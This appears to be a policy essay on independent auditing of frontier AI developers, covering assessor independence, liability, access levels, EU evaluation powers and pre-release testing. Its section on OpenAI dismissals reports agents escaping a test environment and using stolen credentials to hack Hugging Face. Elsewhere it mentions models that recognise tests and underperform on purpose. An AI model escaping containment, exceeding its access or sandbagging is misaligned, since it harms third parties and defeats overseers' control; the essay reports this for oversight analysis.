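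Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for all of Enron's existence. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt within weeks. An auditor that also does consulting for a client risks losing both sources of income if it disputes the client's accounts.

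Andersen would probably have satisfied the main independence rules in Illinois. The Act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's results. Andersen didn't own part of Enron, and its audit fee didn't depend on the result. A court might decide that a large consulting contract is a financial interest, or that the Act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards brings in stricter rules from accounting. The auditor also has to disclose conflicts of interest. But a legislature that wants to ban auditors from consulting for the companies they audit should do so explicitly, as Congress largely did for listed companies in 2002.

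In AI, the equivalent would be an evaluator that also sells the developer training data, security advice or help with its safety framework. California's AB 1405 is stricter than Illinois on this point. According to the digest published by CalMatters, it bans auditors from auditing a company if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

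Even without consulting work, an assessor may depend too much on one customer. The Massachusetts amendment requires "no financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer but doesn't set a numerical limit. International ethics rules for accountants treat it as a warning sign when one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's income. To stay below 15% with customers of equal size, an assessor needs at least seven. Accounting firms can easily find that many, but an organization that tests only frontier models may not. If a law set a similar limit, specialized evaluators would need some income from grants, public contracts or other industries.

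An evaluator funded by donations can still depend on AI companies for access. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has relied on donors and, at least until 2025, declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to examine their unreleased models. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), republished from CalMatters, quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less need to be tactful, though how much it should be allowed to see is a separate decision.

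### Qualifications, job changes and rotation

A customer could learn much more from a federal license than from a listing on California's register. To join the register, an auditor supplies information, pays a fee and accepts rules of conduct, and the public can report misconduct. To obtain a license under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. SB 813's designation falls between the two. The text in GovBuddy requires the state to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and handling of conflicts, and to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

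AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. This avoids regulating them twice, since they already answer to a state accountancy board. The exemption could give large accounting firms an advantage in compliance audits, which suit their skills. These firms would need to hire specialists before they should be trusted to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

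Massachusetts would let the attorney general publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on the quality of their reasoning and their record of finding real problems. This might reward thoroughness in a market where developers would otherwise prefer a quick and friendly evaluator. However, the criteria also include feedback from developers, who could mark down the evaluators that gave them the most trouble. The attorney general should therefore give that feedback little weight, or use it only to check facts.

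AB 1405's rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. According to the digest, the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apparently apply as soon as their work on it ends. The New York bill would let the regulator ban such moves for a period after an employee leaves the verifier.

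Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a developer, and some will want to go back, so a long ban, such as five years, could leave the assessors with hardly anyone to hire. Twelve months, as in the earlier California draft, seems reasonable for the people who lead an audit or sign the report.

None of these frontier laws and bills requires a developer to change assessors after a fixed time, although federal and New York regulators could add such a rule. A new team is more likely to question things the old one had stopped noticing, but it has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office reported that most large accounting firms expected first-year audit costs to rise by more than 20% if companies had to change audit firms. American law requires the lead audit partner, rather than the firm, to change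 after five years. The EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions allowed.

Five years is a long time in AI. A sensible rule for the first few years might allow the same testing organization to stay but require a new lead assessor every two years. It could also require a second organization to run some of the most important tests, which would train another possible assessor.

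### What happens to an assessor that gets it wrong

Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards, and the model then helps a terrorist kill a thousand people. Under the FRONTIER Act, the victims' families could hardly ever sue the IVO, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused the death or serious injury. The Act makes no exception for property damage, so an electricity company that lost $5 billion couldn't recover anything, even from an IVO that had knowingly lied.

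Assessors probably need some protection from liability. An assessor with $20 million in yearly income can't pay a billion-dollar claim, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Without a limit on liability, the most careful organizations might be the first to stay away. But solving this problem doesn't require near-total immunity. A law could instead make an IVO liable for gross negligence up to, say, ten times its fee. An assessor paid $2 million would then risk $20 million, a serious loss but one an insurer could plausibly cover.

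The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a license. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified fails to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every imaginable weakness so that one matches whatever later goes wrong. A report with 200 warnings could protect the IVO while leaving the regulator unsure which three are urgent. Requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity would help.

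The threat to revoke an IVO's license is credible only if others can take over its work. Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, which left large companies with four big accounting firms instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. If only two IVOs had licenses, an Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one's license, even if its work had been very bad.

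An assessor's approval can also affect the developer's liability. An early draft of SB 813, in the bill history published by CalMatters, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Such a certificate could save a developer a lot of money in court, which would create demand for lenient certifiers. Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit carried out to a recognized standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This is much better while assessors' methods are still new.

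### The OpenAI dismissals

Assessors need the developer's employees to answer their questions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team, in a dispute that has raised doubts about how freely such employees can speak.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported their dismissals on October 1.

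OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

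The researchers gave a different account in a letter published on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason, given only orally, was the way Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting work and failed to remove after Wang asked. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

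The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee can share too much with an evaluator, and a company is entitled to protect information such as a customer's data. But whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the episode would make a cautious employee elsewhere hesitate to volunteer an awkward fact, and rules on the assessor's ownership and fees don't address that problem.

A law could reduce the risk on both sides. Before an assessment starts, the developer and the assessor could agree in writing on what the contact may share and who decides doubtful cases. If the developer dismissed or replaced the contact during the assessment or within six months afterward, it would have to notify the regulator and give its reasons. The developer could still dismiss someone for misconduct, but the regulator would receive an explanation, which the developer has not given the public in this case.

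### A law that few companies visibly followed

New York City's experience shows the risk of letting companies decide whether an audit law applies to them. Since 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 (4.6%) and the required notices to job applicants from only 13.

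Nobody could tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law or may have concluded that it is exempt. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller also criticized the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

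Frontier AI laws should do better on this point. They cover a handful of famous companies that meet thresholds based on computing power and revenue, and New York and Illinois require the large ones to register. A journalist could quickly notice a missing Illinois audit. California's chatbot audits are closer to the hiring law, since many smaller companies may have to decide whether their product meets a definition. If a state published a list of the companies it believes are covered, any that disagreed would at least have to explain why.

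### Too few assessors, or too early

The number of qualified assessors is the most serious practical limit, and it matters much more for testing than for auditing. If ten large developers fell under a law, Illinois would need ten compliance audits a year, while Massachusetts would need those plus about 30 rounds of evaluation. If different specialists handled weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, those rounds would become about 90 separate pieces of work, many requiring skills that the developers are also competing to hire.

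The laws have several ways to deal with a shortage of testers. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one with room for new work. An IVO could also subcontract to specialists while remaining responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is riskier, because a company can discourage applicants by offering poor terms. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to show what it offered and whom it turned down.

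Waiting for the market to develop before passing a law may not work either, because few organizations will hire biologists and build secure laboratories without knowing whether they will have customers. A legal duty with a start date two years away gives them a reason to invest, and Massachusetts would also fund new evaluators.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. If each tester costs an employer $400,000 a year, an assumed figure, a team of ten working for three months might cost $1 million in salaries, plus computing and security. But even three evaluations at $2 million each would amount to 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.03% for one with $20 billion. The burden could be heavier for a developer near the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold, but it would owe only the compliance audit and would already have spent at least $1 billion on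 AI.

Business groups have mostly argued that states are acting too early. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405 in August 2025, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the group opposed both laws Governor Newsom signed, partly because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. At a hearing summarized by Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust.

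The Chamber's point has some force, because a customer may take a registration number as a sign of quality when it mainly shows that an auditor has paid a fee and accepted rules of conduct. The objection is weaker against Illinois, where the auditor checks the company's conduct against its own framework and the duties in the Act, which doesn't require an agreed science of AI safety. California's SB 813 also tries to limit duplication by requiring the state to accept, where practicable, suitable audits prepared for similar rules elsewhere. Illinois can accept a federal regime in place of its own only if that regime requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

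OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, Xinhua reported. Neither law requires OpenAI to hire anyone, so supporting them placed little burden on it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had removed a yearly independent audit from the bill. The Senate floor analysis of SB 813 lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law carries out a main recommendation of the Governor's expert panel. According to Lost Coast Outpost, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, and the chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to independent evaluation.

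Independent evaluation has broad support, but a company can support it and still want to choose the evaluator, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same people again. Some opponents also have a point about timing, so the best course is probably to require compliance audits now, as Illinois has done, and phase in outside tests for the few largest developers as assessors become available. Payment through a common fund should start with the first audits, because it will be harder to introduce once assessors have built their businesses on pleasing the companies they assess.

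## Giving testers access and publishing what they find

Suppose a developer says its model gives novices no useful help in growing a dangerous virus. Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to check this claim if the developer gives them access only to the public chatbot. A law that requires outside testing therefore also has to specify what testers may see and how much of their findings they may publish.

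The debate over access dates largely from January 2024. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors learn too little if they can only send queries and read the answers. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly been limited to this, and proposals for mandatory audits often didn't say what access auditors would get. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

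### What each level of access allows

The evaluator can use an ordinary account to pose as a novice and ask the public chatbot for help with the virus. This tests the product people use, including its filters and system prompt. If the chatbot gives useful instructions, the developer's claim is false. A refusal proves much less, because the evaluator can't tell whether the model can't provide useful instructions, was trained to refuse, or produced an answer that a separate filter blocked.

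*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to queries than Casper and colleagues are. It calls them the minimum for an informative audit, since they produce concrete evidence about a particular system and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more than queries, so the two papers are compatible.

The evaluator learns more by querying the model with its filters off, or by querying a version trained without refusals. If novices get no useful help even then, the claim that the model doesn't help them no longer depends on its safeguards. Comparing results with and without each filter also shows how much that filter contributes. But the model might still have an ability that these queries don't reveal.

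Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working out its answer. Developers often hide this text from users or summarize it, but the full version may reveal that the model recognized it was being tested or answered badly on purpose. The probabilities behind each word can show that the model came close to giving a harmful answer. Logs of real use show whether anyone has asked for help with a virus and how the model responded. However, traces can be incomplete, and logs record only what users have tried so far. Logs also contain private conversations, so an evaluator may have to work with anonymized samples.

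Access to the weights and activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) allows much stronger tests. The evaluator can fine-tune the model to see whether a little training brings out a hidden ability. It can also calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past the model's refusals, instead of guessing. The evaluator can run these tests on the developer's servers without being able to download the weights. But it can't tell from the weights alone how the developer trained the model or whether the developer has a more dangerous one that it hasn't disclosed.

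Training records help answer both questions. They can show whether the virus test's questions were in the training data and whether the developer removed risky biology papers. Records of computing power can also reveal models the developer hasn't disclosed. If a company used 5 × 10^26 operations in a year and its known projects account for only 3 × 10^26, the auditor should ask what the other 2 × 10^26 were used for.

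Staff interviews and internal documents show how the company made its decisions. An email might show that an earlier test found the model substantially helped novices, and that a manager then ordered a new test with easier conditions. Only such evidence can establish whether the company followed its own release procedure, but it provides little information about what the model can do.

### Four levels of assurance

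The January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues groups these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | Time and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
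| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Weights and internals of all models; any relevant person or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
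| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 seems the most valuable for a regulator, because an AAL-1 auditor mostly relies on the company's statements about anything the auditor can't test. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model under test is the one customers receive.

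A statute could set a minimum level of access for each kind of claim, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate it in each contract. It should also set consequences for companies that refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and an evaluator that works for several companies could pass one company's methods to another. Illinois therefore lets a large developer impose security rules on its auditor. The rules may limit note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and keep what it learns confidential.

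Companies use similar arrangements in mergers, where a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential data but takes no part in commercial decisions. An AI auditor could likewise give its biologists the virus results and its engineers the security records, so that few people see everything. Technical protections are less mature. OpenMined, a maker of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small models not in commercial use.

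The evaluator needs protection as well, so contracts should forbid the developer to train on the test questions.

Security rules can also make an audit worse. An auditor who can't take notes may misremember a figure, and a second auditor can't check work that left no record. The Illinois Act requires the rules to serve purposes such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but it doesn't expressly forbid rules that impede the audit. A simple improvement would be to let auditors take full notes and store the notes in a locked room at the company, where the regulator could inspect them.

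### Who may read the Illinois report

The Illinois law gives the auditor much more access than it gives the state. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the law. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive the audit report only after the developer has redacted it.

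The developer may redact the report without official approval where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

Both state bodies can request the report, but the relevant clause provides for a version "with redactions" made on the same permitted grounds. The Act never expressly entitles them to the full text. Another clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, but they didn't specify how.

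The Attorney General could argue that the right to request a report must cover more than the redacted copy the developer already has to send. A court might accept this argument, or order the developer to produce the full report in a lawsuit. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to sue, and that reason may be in the redacted passage.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill protects a developer's safety staff if they tell the state about a violation or a substantial danger. It doesn't clearly protect the auditor, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality. An employee might therefore report a problem that the auditor doesn't disclose.

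The legislature could fix most of this by letting the Attorney General obtain the full report on request. Officials could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's offices, which would address the reasonable concern that a state agency is easier to hack than an AI company. The exemption from public records requests already exists.

### The AI Office's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a right of access to those models. The Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

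The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission may demand the weights, the source code, access to the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, a protection that Illinois lacks. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the Commission's queries where necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps test questions secret but leaves less evidence if an expert misuses the access.

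The Commission also has more control over secrecy. Once it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify its confidentiality claims document by document and describe each redaction. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also overrule the company's objection and disclose the information after giving at least a week's notice.

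These powers are new, and the office has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office's first formal requests, on August 24, were for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked what access companies give outside evaluators and how those companies follow up on the evaluators' recommendations.

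A company might also argue that Article 92 doesn't apply to a model it has never released, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

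The office is now considering longer and deeper evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop will also cover what embedded evaluators may publish and when a company may delay or redact their findings. Evaluators will be in a much better position if the office settles these questions before the first evaluations begin than if they have to negotiate while working inside the company.

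### Researchers whom nobody hired

Article 92 gives access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. A university researcher who wants to test a commercial chatbot normally has to use an ordinary account and accept the company's terms of service. If those terms forbid users to bypass safeguards, the ban covers researchers who want to report a weakness as well as criminals. According to Brundage and colleagues, such terms and the way companies enforce them can make researchers fear account suspensions or legal action for testing a model or publishing the results.

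Computer security researchers have faced the same problem. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users may not count as security research.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account bans. To qualify, researchers would have to test under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show they had met these conditions. This requirement largely addresses the concern that criminals would pose as researchers, since someone who used a chatbot's answers to make a weapon would be very unlikely to meet them.

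Companies could also ask researchers to register before testing, which would help companies tell research from an attack. But a company could refuse to register its critics, or it could give registered accounts a safer version of the model than other users get. Registration should therefore give researchers extra access, such as higher usage limits, but they should not need it for legal protection.

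Developers could adopt much of this without a law by publishing permission to test, a channel for reporting flaws and a promise not to retaliate. Many software companies already do so for security flaws. An AI reporting channel needs a wider scope, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm may have no security flaw in the usual sense. Researchers should report the model version, the messages that caused the failure and how often it recurred. They should also report whether the same messages cause the failure in other companies' models, since a shared reporting office could then warn all the affected developers at once. If a company did nothing for, say, 90 days, the researcher could publish the finding but leave out instructions that would help an attacker.

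The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right, but the EU could add one.

### What the public should get

Some details should stay secret. Publishing the exact wording an evaluator used to make a model explain how to grow a virus would help attackers, and a full account of the training method could save a competitor years of work. But a result usually reveals much less than the method behind it. The sentence a developer would most like to remove may be "Four of twenty novices completed the procedure," but a competitor could learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model.

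Results should be public unless the developer can convince someone else that a particular result is dangerous or commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and settling disputes over redactions by arbitration. The regulator should always be able to read the full report, because it can't judge a redaction without seeing what was removed.

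Access also doesn't reveal every judgement behind a safety claim. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. A published summary could do part of this work. At the least, it should state:

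- who did the assessment, who paid for it and any conflicts of interest;
- which models and versions the assessors examined, and when;
- what access they requested, what they received and what the company refused;
- which conclusions rest on the company's word;
- the main results, including unfavorable ones, and what the company counted as safe enough;
- the assessors' recommendations and the company's response;
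- what the company redacted, on what grounds, and whether the missing material affects the conclusions;
- when the conclusions expire or need another check.

The assessor should sign the summary to confirm that it is fair. Illinois requires the audit report to cover some of these points, including the method, the kind of information reviewed and conflicts of interest. But the developer publishes the high-level summary that most people will read, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to approve it.

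## Timing the tests and deciding whether release must wait

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, three days before the developer plans to launch it. The American state laws would let the launch go ahead if the developer published the finding and its own safety framework allowed the release. A legislature that wants a different outcome has to decide when developers must test and what they may not do after a bad result.

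### When to test

The earliest useful time to test a model is before the developer's own staff start using it. Employees often let a new model work on the company's code and computers long before customers get it, so a model that evades its controls can do damage during that period. Whether the model refuses harmful requests matters less at this stage because few employees would use it to commit crimes.

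Just before public release, testers can examine the product roughly as customers will get it. A month earlier, the developer may still be changing the filters, so the test results may not apply to the version it launches.

Repeating tests at fixed intervals can catch weaknesses that appear later, such as a new way of getting past the model's refusals. If a weakness appears at a random time and the next test finds it, it goes undetected for an average of 60 days when tests are 120 days apart, and six months when they are a year apart.

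A test after an incident can focus on the failure and check whether the fix works. The Illinois Act requires developers to report serious incidents but doesn't require a new test.

### What a result can trigger

The mildest requirement is that developers publish a report. The Illinois General Assembly requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time. California and New York take the same approach.

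Illinois also has a rule that resembles a permit. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety.

A stricter approach is to have developers notify a regulator. Illinois requires large developers to send its emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The Act doesn't give the agency power to stop the use.

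A waiting period delays release so that officials can examine the model. The federal executive order of June 2026 invites developers to accept one.

China goes further by requiring companies to complete a security assessment and filing before they open a service to the public. The regulator reviews the filing, which makes it an approval in practice. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, about two weeks after the current rules took effect. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. An approval system can therefore handle many products, though these figures don't show how many companies gave up or how long the others waited.

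U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation program. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that took part and did badly could apparently still release the model.

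| Rule | Timing | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | At or before release | The developer publishes a summary and may release the model |
| Illinois, internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule | The state receives a summary |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not specified |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Before release | None specified; only refusing the evaluation bars release |
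| China | Before a public service opens | The regulator can withhold approval |

### How federal practice changed in 2026

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory approval. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements too, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. These arrangements were voluntary.

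By then, officials were worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It required officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

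The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The public may have to wait longer, since these partners get the model first. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find.

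Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Three days later, the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

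In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending the model, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

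On June 26 the Commerce Secretary let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The public couldn't check this against a CAISI report. In June, according to Gizmodo, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

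OpenAI had meanwhile previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned an open launch. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to about 20 government-approved companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

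Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". The framework exempts open-weight models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the executive order had classified the hacking benchmark and the coverage threshold, but not the framework itself.

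### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare. Conner makes the fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a license, Conner argues, but together the steps let the administration set standards for models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use them. The framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

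Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argued that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice made preapproval mandatory.

The claim is too strong legally, since a developer could still release a model without asking anyone. The order doesn't require a permit, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit requirement that had no plausible basis in a statute. The Commerce Department relied on existing export-control powers, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of its kind.

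In practice, though, a company with billions of dollars at stake would be reckless to do so. Conner's description fits how the few leading developers of closed models now have to behave. The system also lacks the features that would make a license useful to them, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, so a company can follow the government's wishes for a month and still not know whether it may launch.

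### The case for approval before release

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that some mistakes cannot be reversed. If an open-weight model turns out to help people make a pathogen, a later fine or better test won't take that ability away. The developer receives much of the profit from an early launch but suffers only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will sometimes launch too soon.

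Requiring approval also gives the regulator its strongest influence before release, when it matters most. A developer waiting for a decision has a good reason to answer an evaluator's questions promptly. After launch, withdrawing the model disrupts everyone who has started to rely on it, which could be many people. Anthropic, for example, described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions.

The June episode shows that the government can get a hosted model withdrawn almost immediately, which weakens the case for approving such models in advance. The case is much stronger for open-weight models, but the White House framework leaves them out, perhaps partly because the framework depends on cooperation. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. But American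 companies publish weights too, and a statute could require them to wait.

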